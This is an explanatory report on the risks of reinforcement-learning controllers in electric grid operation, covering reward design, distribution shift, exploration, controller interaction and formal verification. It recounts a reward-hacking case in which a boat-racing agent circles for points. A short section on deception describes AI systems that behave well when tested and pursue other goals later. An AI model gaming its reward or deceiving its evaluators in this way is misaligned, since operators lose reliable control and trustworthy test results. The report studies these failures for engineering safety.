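# Safeguards for machine learning controllers in electric grid operations

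## How a power grid is kept stable and where learned controllers fit in

An electric power grid is the network of generators, lines, transformers and switches that carries electricity from power stations to customers. The transmission grid carries it over long distances at roughly 100,000 to 765,000 volts, and a transmission system operator manages this part from a control centre. Transformers then lower the voltage for the distribution grid, which serves streets and buildings. Grids store very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption second by second. Operators could not do this by hand, and automatic equipment that follows rules written by engineers has long done most of the work.

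Researchers and a few operators are now trying learned controllers, which get their rule for choosing actions from data or simulated experience. Whether it is safe to connect one depends on the controller itself, how fast the grid deteriorates after a bad action, and what else can act in that time.

### Frequency, voltage and line loading

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints that operators must respect at all times. Generation must balance consumption, voltage must stay in a safe range, and no line may carry more power than its materials can withstand.

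Frequency is the gauge of the balance. On an alternating-current grid the voltage swings back and forth 50 times a second in Europe and most of Asia, and 60 times in North America. That rate comes from the turning speed of the large generators, which rotate in step with one another across the whole interconnected grid. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, and they slow down. A surplus speeds them up. The rate of change in the first moments is

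$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{\Delta P \times f_0}{2 \times H \times S}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the shortfall in power, $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $S$ is the generating capacity in operation. $H$ is the inertia, in seconds: the time for which the spinning machines could deliver their full rated output from stored energy alone. The stored energy at normal speed is therefore $H \times S$, and the 2 appears because energy grows with the square of speed.

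If a 2 GW power station drops out of a 50 Hz system with 50 GW of capacity and an inertia of 4 seconds, the frequency starts to fall at (2 × 50)/(2 × 4 × 50) = 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49.0 Hz in four seconds, and at that level grids in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers automatically. With half the inertia, it would take two seconds. The low-inertia case matters more each year because solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and add no inertia unless designed to imitate it. Four seconds is too short for a human operator, or a controller that acts every five minutes, to do anything useful.

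Substations on the same grid share a frequency but can have quite different voltages. Engineers express voltage in per unit, as a fraction of the nominal value, and the normal operating range is typically 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power flow that oscillates between pieces of equipment without delivering net energy. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so generators, capacitor banks and similar devices have to supply or absorb it close to where the problem is. Low voltage can get progressively worse because some equipment draws more current to get the same power, and the extra current lowers the voltage further. High voltage damages insulation and can cause generators to disconnect.

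Heat limits how much power a line can carry. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground, and disconnecting it is often better than letting the damage happen. Its flow then spreads over the remaining lines according to the physics of the network. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that this can overload other lines in turn, starting a cascading failure. Operators can't choose the route power takes, so they can shift flows only indirectly. They can pay some power stations to produce more and others less, or they can change the grid's topology by switching a line in or out or by splitting a substation into two electrically separate nodes. Changing the topology costs next to nothing, and much of the research on learned control of transmission grids is about it.

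### The N-1 criterion

A grid with every line inside its limit can still be one failure away from an overload. Suppose two parallel lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, are carrying 600 MW each. If one trips, the other has to take 1,200 MW. The N-1 criterion rules this out by requiring the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single major component, so the two lines together may carry no more than 1,000 MW. Much of a grid's apparent spare capacity is there for this reason, and a controller that scores well by using it up makes the grid less safe.

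Checking the criterion takes a great deal of computing. The control centre's energy management system, the software that collects measurements and sends commands, first estimates the present state of the grid and then simulates the loss of individual components, one at a time. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which covers 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, simulates about 10,000 of these contingencies every few minutes, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*. Full alternating-current calculations are too slow at that scale, so the industry uses a simplified version that leaves out voltage magnitudes and reactive power, which means a switching action can pass the check and still cause a voltage problem.

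N-1 also only partly protects against a controller's own mistakes. If the controller wrongly opens one line, the grid should survive, because the loss of that line has already been simulated. But if it reconfigures several substations in one step, or opens a line just as a storm takes out another, the grid may be in a state that no one has simulated.

### Control layers by speed

Protective relays are the fastest layer. They detect a fault from local measurements and trip a circuit breaker, typically within tens of milliseconds.

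The generators' own controls act next, over seconds. A voltage regulator adjusts the machine's magnetic field to hold the voltage at its terminals. A governor opens or closes the turbine's valves as the frequency changes, usually in proportion to the change. With a common setting, 5 per cent droop, a 5 per cent fall in frequency would raise output by the machine's entire rated capacity. On the 50 GW system above, an extra 2 GW is 4 per cent of capacity. If every generator took part and had room to spare, the frequency would settle 0.1 Hz low, at 49.9 Hz, after a deeper dip while the turbines caught up. Governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 50 Hz.

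Automatic generation control corrects deviations in frequency and in flows to neighbouring grids over seconds to minutes. A central computer compares both with their targets and sends new set-points to selected power plants every few seconds. In continental Europe, each control area runs its own version, a load frequency controller that activates what Europeans call secondary reserves, as MathWorks' *Energy Speaker Series* describes.

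Dispatch is the slowest layer, operating over minutes to hours. Operators and market software decide which plants run and at what output, call on slower reserves, and rearrange the network around maintenance and congestion. Swissgrid (2022), the Swiss transmission operator, gives an activation time of 12.5 minutes for one such reserve, the fast tertiary energy that European operators trade across borders.

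How well the layers compensate for one another depends on the error. If a controller at the dispatch level orders too little generation, automatic generation control and the governors make up the difference for as long as their reserves last. If it opens the wrong line, they help little, because total generation and consumption may still balance. That leaves the relays, any emergency scheme that engineers have set up for the resulting overload, and the operator.

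### Reinforcement learning

Engineers can fit a controller to data in several ways, but the research on grid operation has concentrated on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. At each step the controller receives a description of the grid, the state: line loadings, generator outputs, which switches are open. It picks an action, such as splitting a substation. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which might be high when all lines have room to spare and low when one is overloaded. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of a weighted sum of the rewards to come,

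$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the next, and so on, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The discount is a real design choice. With five-minute steps and $\gamma$ = 0.99, an overload a day from now weighs about 6 per cent as much as one happening immediately.

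An engineer writes the reward, and training determines the policy. Training takes place mostly in simulation, because trial and error on a live grid would cause real overloads. The French transmission operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competition in 2019 and supplies the open-source simulator Grid2Op, which presents the grid at five-minute intervals. Conventional methods struggle to choose among grid topologies because the number of possibilities grows very quickly with the number of substations, and van der Sar and colleagues note that optimisation methods which include all of them do not scale. A trained policy is attractive because most of its computation is done beforehand, so it can select an action immediately.

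### Forecasting, advice and closed-loop control

Machine learning can be used in a control room in three roles, which differ in how directly the model's output affects equipment. A forecasting model predicts demand, wind or solar output, and a bad prediction leads someone to buy the wrong amount of reserve. An advisory system proposes an action, and a person decides whether to take it. A closed-loop controller sends commands without human approval. These roles overlap in practice, since a forecast that feeds directly into an automatic dispatch program is part of a control loop even if its owner calls it a forecasting tool.

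Forecasting is an old and widespread use of machine learning in power grids. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had investigated neural networks for predicting grid load by 1990. The Texas operator ERCOT, which serves more than 27 million customers, lists two current uses in its published inventory, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025): real-time forecasts of battery charge and of large flexible loads, and a tool, still in development, for spotting anomalies in market prices. It lists faster real-time optimisation and recommendations to operators during emergencies only as potential uses. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done.

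In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reported in October that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back broader use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. This is a nuisance when the system produces forecasts, but if it were a controller, nobody could investigate an incident properly.

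Most of the new work is going into advisory tools. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, drew on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. Its working group selected five use cases based on maturity and interest: renewable forecasting, security assessment, alarm handling, visual inspection and congestion management. All five fit into an operator's existing workflow. However, the survey dates from late 2022 and early 2023, and the tools have advanced since then.

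*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a careful way to advise operators on switching. The tool, from the Dutch operator TenneT, covers a part of the 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. On the evening before each business day, it screens the permitted topologies with the fast simplified calculation, then searches for sequences of switching actions that keep the grid within N-1 limits without too much switching. It narrows the results to 20 or 30 plans. The simulator that operators already use then runs a full alternating-current check on those plans, and the operator chooses. All this may take an hour, which is acceptable the night before. The tool uses optimisation rather than a learned policy, so it is an example of how a control room can vet machine-made switching plans but provides little evidence about learned controllers.

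Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that AI4REALNET, a European research project, has released AINETUS, a set of components that includes reinforcement-learning agents for managing congestion. AINETUS supports human operators' decisions, and one of its use cases is to alert the operator when gaps in the data rule out full autonomy.

In the United States, the largest effort is the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to apply AI and supercomputing to science and energy. For the grid, the department wants planning and operating decisions to be 20 to 100 times faster. The projects meant to achieve this are mostly simulators and assistants. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year, $14.2 million project to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24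 hours, chiefly to plan for new loads. Argonne National Laboratory is developing GridMind, which reasons across several analysis tools and makes recommendations, though one of its developers says it "doesn't replace operators".

GENCO, a neural network from IBM Research and partners that approximates grid calculations, is the most informative of the American examples because its developers have explained how far to trust it. They validated it on a year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-node transmission network. It computes power flows up to 30 times faster than a conventional alternating-current solver, but they do not offer it as a replacement for the tools in real-time use. They recommend using GENCO to evaluate most of the scenarios, flagging any result that violates a limit or fails to conserve power, and passing the flagged cases to a conventional solver. This works because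 a power-flow solution is easy to check by testing whether the flows into and out of each node balance. There is no equally simple test for a control action, because its quality depends on what the grid does next.

Chinese utilities have gone further in putting AI into control rooms, though still mainly to help dispatchers. The State Grid company in Jiaxing, Zhejiang province, uses a "virtual chief dispatcher" called Qihang on its distribution network to detect anomalies, draft operating tickets and place calls. A company dispatcher quoted in China Daily (2025) says it cut the time spent looking up information by 30 per cent. Seetao's *The world's first native power professional large-scale model has been released!* (2025) reports that a model demonstrated in Dali, Yunnan, cut the preparation of dispatch plans from hours to minutes. Both figures come from the developers' side. Gao Hongchao,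 a scientist with China's national project on virtual power plants, said in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that current law cannot assign responsibility for a tool's errors, so a grid that puts reliability first mostly uses AI to assist decisions.

### How much closed-loop learned control there is

Learned controllers do very little in grid operations, as far as the public record shows. The clearest case on a transmission grid is Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot, which decides how much balancing energy Switzerland needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without human approval. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* says that the company brought it into live operation between January and May 2025. A Swissgrid job advertisement says that machine learning models and optimisation problems power the autopilot. This most likely means that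 a learned forecast of the imbalance feeds a more conventional optimiser, which would make the autopilot only partly a learned controller.

The first version of Swissgrid's system only made recommendations, and operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to increase its use, and then removed the approval step. Operators now keep an overview and regularly check and categorise the results, which sounds more like reviewing decisions afterwards than approving them beforehand. Other busy control rooms will face the same pressure, because considering recommendations takes operators' attention and automating the decisions is one way to free it.

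The autopilot also works where other reserves can compensate for its errors. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that the autopilot draws first on the slower, traditionally manual reserves and keeps the fast automatic ones for critical situations. If it activates too little, the fast reserves make up the shortfall, which leaves less of them for the next disturbance. Its published description does not mention switching lines or setting voltages, where an error would have no similar backup.

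The other documented case is a reinforcement-learning prototype for voltage control in the control centre of China's Jiangsu province. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports that the prototype exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. For North America, the published material from ERCOT and the national laboratories describes forecasting, simulation and advice, but no learned policy that sends commands to a transmission grid. The true count may be higher, because operators have no general duty to publish what runs in their control rooms and English-language coverage of Chinese dispatch centres is thin. With so few documented cases, there is almost no operating record from which to estimate how often a learned controller would fail on a live transmission grid, and the evidence about how such controllers fail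 comes overwhelmingly from simulation.

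## How a learned controller can go wrong

A learned controller can do harm even when its software has no bugs and its training went as planned. The policy may score well because the score leaves out something the operator needs, or it may work in the simulator and fail on the real grid. *Learning to control in power systems* (Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) applies a general classification of AI accidents to electricity. It concentrates on four safety problems and illustrates them with two case studies, one in frequency regulation and one in distribution grid control. It also gives engineers guidelines for addressing these risks from the start of the design. Other researchers have since quantified some of these risks.

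### A voltage reward and what it omits

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, tested learned voltage control together with ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid in six US states. Despite the title, all the tests ran on computer models. The agent, as the field calls a controller trained by reinforcement learning, starts with a grid whose voltages are out of range and changes generator or transformer settings to correct them. After each attempt it receives the reward

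$$r = \begin{cases} R_p + F_p & \text{if every bus is between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit} \\ -R_n + F_n & \text{if some bus is outside that band but all are between 0.8 and 1.2} \\ R_{penalty} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A bus is a node of the grid, where lines, generators and customers connect. $R_p$ and $R_n$ are positive numbers, and $R_{penalty}$ is a large negative number that also applies to collapse, when the power-flow calculation finds no solution. The $F$ terms are optional. The score for an episode is the average over the agent's attempts, so without the $F$ terms, success on the first attempt earns $R_p$ and success on the second earns only $(R_p - R_n)/2$.

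This is a reasonable first attempt, since operators do want every voltage in that band. But the reward is flat inside the band. A bus at 1.049 per unit scores the same as one at 1.00, although a small disturbance would push it over the limit. It is also flat over a wide range outside. One bus at 0.949 costs exactly as much as every bus at 0.82, so an agent that can't bring the last bus into the band gains nothing by keeping the others from getting worse. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, cite a voltage measure that avoids this problem by adding up how far each bus lies outside the band:

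$$\sum_i \max(|V_i - 1| - 0.05,\ 0)$$

This gets worse as the voltages do, though it is still zero everywhere inside the band.

Neither formula has a term for reactive power reserves. An agent could bring every bus into range by running three generators at their reactive limits, but those generators would then have no reserve to support the voltage after the next outage. The N-1 criterion exists to prevent this, but a reward computed from present voltages does not include it.

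Shi and colleagues measured the effect of leaving equipment wear out of a controller's objective. Many transformers have a tap changer, a mechanical switch that adjusts the output voltage in small steps by changing the ratio between the windings. Every movement wears the contacts. The researchers gave agents control of 17 such transformers on a synthetic 200-bus model of Illinois and ran 10,000 test cases. The first agent, whose objective had no term for equipment use, moved all 17 transformers in 2,605 cases and 16 of them in another 7,223.

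The reward explains this behaviour, because it did not penalise movement and was highest for a fix at the first attempt. A network that outputs a setting for each of 17 transformers will also rarely match the present settings by chance. The researchers then set $F_p$ and $F_n$ to $\varepsilon N$, where $N$ is the number of transformers left untouched and $\varepsilon$ is the bonus for each. With $\varepsilon$ = 2, the first agent's average fell from 16.2 movements per case to 10.6. With $\varepsilon$ = 3, it never moved more than 11 transformers.

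The results also varied considerably between agents trained with the same reward. At $\varepsilon$ = 2, the three agents averaged 10.6, 12.1 and 14.4 movements. An engineer who approves a reward therefore still has to test each trained policy, because the same reward can produce different behaviour.

The bonus can make doing nothing score better than correcting the voltages if the designer sets it too high, because an agent collects it whether or not the voltages are in range. If a correction takes $k$ movements, making it earns $R_p + \varepsilon(17 - k)$ and doing nothing earns $-R_n + 17\varepsilon$, so doing nothing scores better when $\varepsilon k$ exceeds $R_p + R_n$. The study's bonus was probably far too small for this to happen. A perfect score in the study's other tests on the 200-bus model was 400, and if $R_p$ was about that here, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 23 before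 doing nothing could score better. Someone still has to do this calculation for every term in the reward.

Tap-changer wear is a side effect, a consequence of the agent's actions that the reward has no term for. An agent that relieves an overloaded line might also cause side effects by pushing power through a neighbouring operator's network or by opening and closing the same circuit breaker many times a day. Shi and colleagues could correct the wear because system operators already cared about it, but designers can't add a reward term for a side effect that no one has thought of.

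### Proxy objectives

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that the controller maximises in place of what the operator wants. The designer chooses the proxy because the two usually increase together during design, but strong optimisation can increase the proxy without producing what the operator wants. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, which describes an agent trained on a boat-racing video game in which points came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. OpenAI explained that designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because what they want is often hard to specify.

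Power losses could produce a less colourful version on a grid. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues added a penalty proportional to total losses, and they report that it improved efficiency. The following calculation is an illustration of where such a term can lead, and not a result of theirs. The loss in a line is the square of the current times the resistance, and delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current. If the voltage rises from 1.00 to 1.05 per unit, losses fall to

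$$\frac{1}{1.05^2} \approx 0.907$$

of their former value, a saving of about 9 per cent. (The saving is smaller where customers' equipment draws more power at a higher voltage.) Inside the permitted band the rest of the reward is flat, so the loss term alone decides where the voltage settles, and it favours the upper limit. No margin remains there. If a large factory then disconnects, the voltage rises further and leaves the band.

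Conventional optimisation programs that minimise losses have the same tendency, but an engineer can open the program, find the limit and change it to 1.03. With a learned policy, the engineer has to change the reward, retrain the policy and check whether the change had the intended effect.

Rewards for line loading involve similar choices. RL2Grid, a benchmark that researchers built with transmission operators, uses a weighted sum that Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, set out:

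$$R = 1.0 \times R_{survive} + 0.5 \times R_{overload} + 0.5 \times R_{cost}$$

The first term is a constant added for every five-minute step in which the grid keeps operating. The second ranges from −1 to 1, penalising overloaded or disconnected lines and rewarding spare capacity. The third ranges from −1 to 0 and penalises energy losses and departures from the planned generation schedule. The developers tuned the weights in an initial search.

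When overload and cost have equal weights, an agent gains by letting the overload score drop by 0.10 whenever this improves the cost score by 0.11. An operator wouldn't use a fixed rate, because spare capacity matters much more in the last few per cent before a line's thermal limit than on a lightly loaded line. The overload term also depends on current flows, so the N-1 criterion affects the reward only indirectly, through the chance that a simulated outage ends the run early and cuts off the survival reward.

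Su and colleagues find that hard physical limits are often difficult to enforce with penalty terms, so raising the penalties may not be enough. Training maximises an expected value, so a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. If the penalty for a violation is 100 points and an action causes one in 10,000 cases, the expected penalty is 0.01 points, and training favours the action whenever it gains more than that. Some methods cap violations with a separate constraint, but the cap often applies to an average over time. A controller could meet a cap of 0.001 per unit on the average excess while sending a bus's voltage to 1.15 per unit in one step out of every 100. A limit that must hold at every step needs a different mechanism, such as a check on each action at run time.

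### Distribution shift

Even a perfect reward shapes a controller's behaviour only in the situations that occur during training. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the controller meets in operation. Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs suit the training examples, but nothing ensures that they suit other situations. In an unfamiliar state, the network still produces an action, usually with no sign that the state is unfamiliar.

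A learned controller can go wrong when the grid differs from the one it was trained on. Lines go out for maintenance, new solar farms and data centres connect, and the computer model of the network always contains some errors. For example, a controller may have learned that raising the voltage at one power station helps a particular town. If the line between them is disconnected, the same action does little for the town and may push the voltage too high near the power station. A controller trained on historical data may also create the mismatch itself, by steering the grid into conditions that the data don't cover because human operators always avoided them.

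The change can be large in frequency control, because inertia varies over the day as wind and solar plants displace conventional generators. Hidalgo-Gonzalez's dissertation, *Learning and Control Systems for the Integration of Renewable Energy into Grids* (2020), uses a twelve-bus test grid with inertia levels from 0.2 to 9 seconds. The same power shortfall makes frequency fall 45 times as fast at the lowest level as at the highest. Hidalgo-Gonzalez computed optimal controllers for different levels of inertia and fitted a single, simpler controller to them. Although the training data covered the variation in inertia, the design also needed virtual inertia, a fast response from power electronics that imitates a spinning machine, to guarantee stability at low inertia.

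Shi and colleagues tested their agents under several kinds of shift, with good results. To imitate errors in the network model, they trained agents on grids with the wrong line impedances (a line's opposition to alternating current) and tested them on the correct grid. One training grid had an 8 per cent error on a single line, another had a 20 per cent error on a single line, and a third had random errors of up to 20 per cent on every line. On the 200-bus model, the agents still corrected the voltages almost as well as those trained on an accurate model, typically in one step, but the errors affected how well they minimised losses.

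The researchers then disconnected the ten most heavily loaded lines on the 200-bus model. They also reduced ISO New England's own network model from about 21,000 buses to 1,200, and used it to train and test an agent with 20 selected outages of one or two components. They then gave this agent ten outages that were not in its training, in 5,000 test cases with different loads and generation. It corrected the voltage in one step every time. This is the strongest evidence in the study's favour, because a policy that had only memorised its training cases would have failed.

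However, 30 outages are a small sample of what can happen on a large grid. The reduced model has about 3,400 branches, which gives nearly 5.8 million possible pairs of branches. The researchers chose the ten new outages for variety and difficulty, but the selection was still limited to what they thought of. Some cases were also easier than they look. On the New England model, a score of 500 meant that the outage itself had fixed the voltage problem before the agent acted.

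The agents trained against a power-flow solver, which calculates the settled state of the grid after each action but leaves out the seconds in between, when voltages swing, relays may trip and other automatic controls respond. It also can't show how the agent would handle a late measurement or an open breaker that the control room believes is closed. The breaker error changes the network much more than a 20 per cent error in an impedance. The study has no comparison with a conventional voltage controller on the same cases, so it doesn't show whether learning was an improvement.

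More recent results are less favourable. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained a policy on a 14-bus grid in the Grid2Op simulator. In normal conditions, it kept the grid running for an average of 164 steps out of 200. When Malik forced a line out of service, the average fell to about 50 steps, or roughly four hours of simulated time, and peak line loading averaged 121 per cent of the limit.

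In the same paper, however, a policy with no safeguard lasted all 200 steps on a 118-bus grid that was not part of its training, with peak loading of 88 per cent. Malik nonetheless concludes that such policies are insufficient for safety-critical control. The policy probably did well because the larger grid had no forced outages and could run for 17 hours with little intervention. The policy could only open a single line or do nothing, and doing nothing may have been enough. The paper describes its set-up inconsistently and still contains a drafting note about missing figures, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. It does show that a policy's survival in one simulated environment is weak evidence that it will survive in another.

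Errors in a controller's inputs can matter as much as changes in the grid. Marzari and colleagues point out that small variations in a neural network's input can make a policy choose an unsafe action. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) demonstrated this on power systems. It added noise designed by an attacker with little knowledge of the system to the measurements, and found that many learned closed-loop controllers were not robust to it. Ordinary sensor noise will seldom be as damaging as noise an attacker designs, so the experiment shows that harmful inputs exist close to normal ones, but doesn't measure how often a controller would receive one by accident.

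### Unsafe exploration

Learning by trial and error requires trying actions whose results are not yet known. One of the algorithms that Shi and colleagues used adds random noise to each action and reduces it as training proceeds. Another includes a bonus for randomness in its objective, so that the agent does not settle too early on one way of acting. On a live grid, the noise would randomly change transformer taps and generator voltages. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that such random decisions may violate critical safety limits, and they consider it unacceptable to use ordinary reinforcement learning directly on a real system.

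The amount of experience an agent needs makes this worse. The tap-changer agents trained on 20,000 scenarios. Running that many on a real grid, at one every five minutes, would take more than two months, and voltages would have to be out of range at the start of each one. An agent would also have to cause collapses to learn from the penalty for them.

Su and colleagues found few examples of controllers being trained in the real world, mainly in low-risk uses such as managing the energy use of buildings, where a bad action might leave an office too warm. They add that some methods designed for safety also have difficulty staying within limits early in training, so they need to train in a simulator first.

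A simulator also lets researchers deliberately train an agent on dangerous states, which an operator could not create thousands of times on a live network. Marzari and colleagues recorded the states in which an agent's actions made the grid unstable, then restarted part of the training from those states. On a six-substation grid, over 50 runs for each method, agents trained this way exceeded the safety limit on line loading less often and earned higher rewards.

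Training in simulation removes the danger from exploration but makes distribution shift more likely, because the policy depends on how closely the simulator matches the grid. Letting the controller keep learning after it is connected could help it adapt to the real grid, but this brings back exploration on real equipment and gradually changes the policy from the one that engineers tested.

### Interaction between controllers

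Most published experiments involve one controller at a time, and Malik leaves coordination between several as an open problem. The way controllers could disrupt one another is still simple enough to illustrate with another calculation.

Suppose that a controller measures how far the voltage at a shared bus is from its target, and at each step removes a fraction $g$ of this error. If $n$ identical controllers act at the same moment on the same measurement, the error $e$ changes from one step to the next as

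$$e_{k+1} = (1 - n g)\, e_k$$

and it dies away only if $ng$ is between 0 and 2. One controller with $g$ = 1 takes a bus from 0.94 to its target of 1.00 in a single step. Two of them take it to 1.06, then back to 0.94, and so on indefinitely. With three, each swing is twice as large as the last.

The agents in the ISO New England study usually corrected voltages in one step, which corresponds to $g$ close to 1, and earned the highest score for doing so. This is harmless when one agent controls all the relevant devices. If two neighbouring operators each installed such an agent, they could have a problem along their border that neither would see when testing alone.

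Conventional voltage controls can disturb one another in the same way. Engineers commonly prevent this by giving devices different time delays, so that one acts first and the others act only if the problem persists. They can do this because they set the delays and gains themselves. A neural network has no gain setting, and the strength of its response may vary with the state of the grid.

When one operator retrains its learned controller, a neighbouring operator's controller faces a grid that behaves differently from the one it was trained on, even though no physical equipment has changed. If one supplier sells the same policy to many utilities, a situation that the policy handles badly may produce the same wrong action in many places at once.

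Controllers don't necessarily each need all the data to coordinate. In Hidalgo-Gonzalez's twelve-bus study, the controller at each node could use up to 22 measurements from around the grid, and cutting this to 10 harmed neither performance nor stability. But those controllers came from one central design, an advantage that companies training their own policies separately would not have.

### Specification errors and deception

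In simulation, researchers have seen excessive tap movements, early grid failure after a line outage and bad actions caused by altered measurements. The drift towards 1.05 per unit and the back-and-forth voltage swings caused by two controllers are still hypothetical. Both follow from the mathematics, but no one has publicly reported either from a learned controller on a live grid. The record of live use is so short that the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

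All of these are ordinary engineering errors in the reward, the training data or the model of the grid. A separate concern in AI safety is deliberate deception, in which a system behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, then pursues a different goal afterwards. There is no known evidence of this in narrow grid controllers, and their design makes it implausible. Their inputs are limited to measurements such as voltages, line loadings and switch positions. Malik's policy has two hidden layers, and Shi and colleagues trained their agents for the 200-bus grid in about 25 minutes on a standard computer. Nothing in such a network's training gives it a concept of being tested or a reason to hide anything. This argument would not apply to a controller built on a general-purpose language model, which has far broader knowledge and abilities.

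A narrow controller can pass its tests and later misbehave for mundane reasons. If every training run ends after 200 steps, training does not penalize a policy for leaving the grid in a fragile state at step 200. If the simulator's model of a transformer is slightly wrong, training may produce a policy that depends on the error. Repeating the same tests would reveal neither problem. Engineers would be more likely to find them with longer runs and a second simulator built by a different team, because a narrow controller's behaviour depends on its input data, not on whether anyone is checking.

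## What can be proved or tested before a controller is connected

Before connecting a machine learning controller to a live grid, engineers can prove limits on its neural network's output, choose a design that cannot destabilise the grid, or run increasingly realistic trials. A proof covers every case in a stated range, but it relies on a mathematical model of the grid. Trials can include details that the model leaves out, although they test only the cases that come up.

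### How to verify a neural network

Developers normally test a trained network on cases that were not in its training data and record the worst result. More samples raise confidence, but the output may still change unexpectedly between any two of them (IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, 2022). Formal verification looks for the worst output over a whole range of inputs, such as every combination of loads between 60 and 100 per cent of their nominal values.

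Most of these networks consist of very simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $h = \max(0, z)$, a function called a ReLU. An optimisation solver can represent this exactly with one extra variable $b$, which must be 0 or 1. If $z$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,b, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-b)$$

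The constraints force $h = z$ when $b = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $b = 0$. Writing every unit this way turns the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then maximises the violation of a limit.

A network with two units is small enough to do by hand. Suppose that it sets a generator's voltage $v$ from one input $x$, the change in demand in hundreds of megawatts, which lies between −1 and 1:

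$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x - 0.5), \qquad v = 1.00 + 0.12\,h_1 - 0.24\,h_2$$

The upper limit is 1.05 per unit. An engineer who tests the network at −1, 0 and 1 gets exactly 1.00 each time. The solver considers the four combinations of $b_1$ and $b_2$:

| $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Range of $x$ | Set-point $v$ | Highest $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 + 0.12$x$ | 1.06 |
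| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.12 − 0.12$x$ | 1.06 |
| 0 | 1 | impossible | | |

The worst case is 1.06, at $x$ = 0.5, so the network can exceed the limit by 0.01. The solver also returns that input, which the engineer can add to the training data.

The number of combinations doubles with every unit, so a network with 750 units has up to $2^{750}$ of them. Solvers can discard most of these in bulk, but exact methods still become too slow for large networks. Newer tools start with an approximation that needs less computation. In the example, the straight line $(x+1)/2$ is never below $h_1$, so replacing $h_1$ with this line gives a guaranteed upper bound of 1.09 on the set-point. If the limit were 1.08, this bound would not prove that the network stays within it, even though the set-point never goes above 1.06. The tool would then split the range at $x = 0$. Because $h_1$ is exactly a straight line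 on each side, the bound drops to 1.06 and the proof succeeds.

The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of these smaller ranges at once on a graphics processor.

### How large a grid the proofs can handle

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) gave the first worst-case guarantees for neural networks that solve optimal power flow, the problem of meeting demand at the lowest cost without breaking the grid's limits. It covered grids of up to 300 buses. The proved worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst found in ordinary testing, and it occurred at the edges of the range of training inputs. Training on a wider range of inputs than the controller will face therefore makes the worst case less severe.

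The largest grid in the recent work on neural networks has 793 buses. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks to predict the voltage at every bus from the loads. They trained one set in the ordinary way and another with a penalty on the worst case that a fast verifier could not rule out. They then compared the largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases with the largest that the full verifier could not exclude, in per unit:

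| Grid | Ordinary training, tested | Ordinary training, proved bound | With penalty, tested | With penalty, proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

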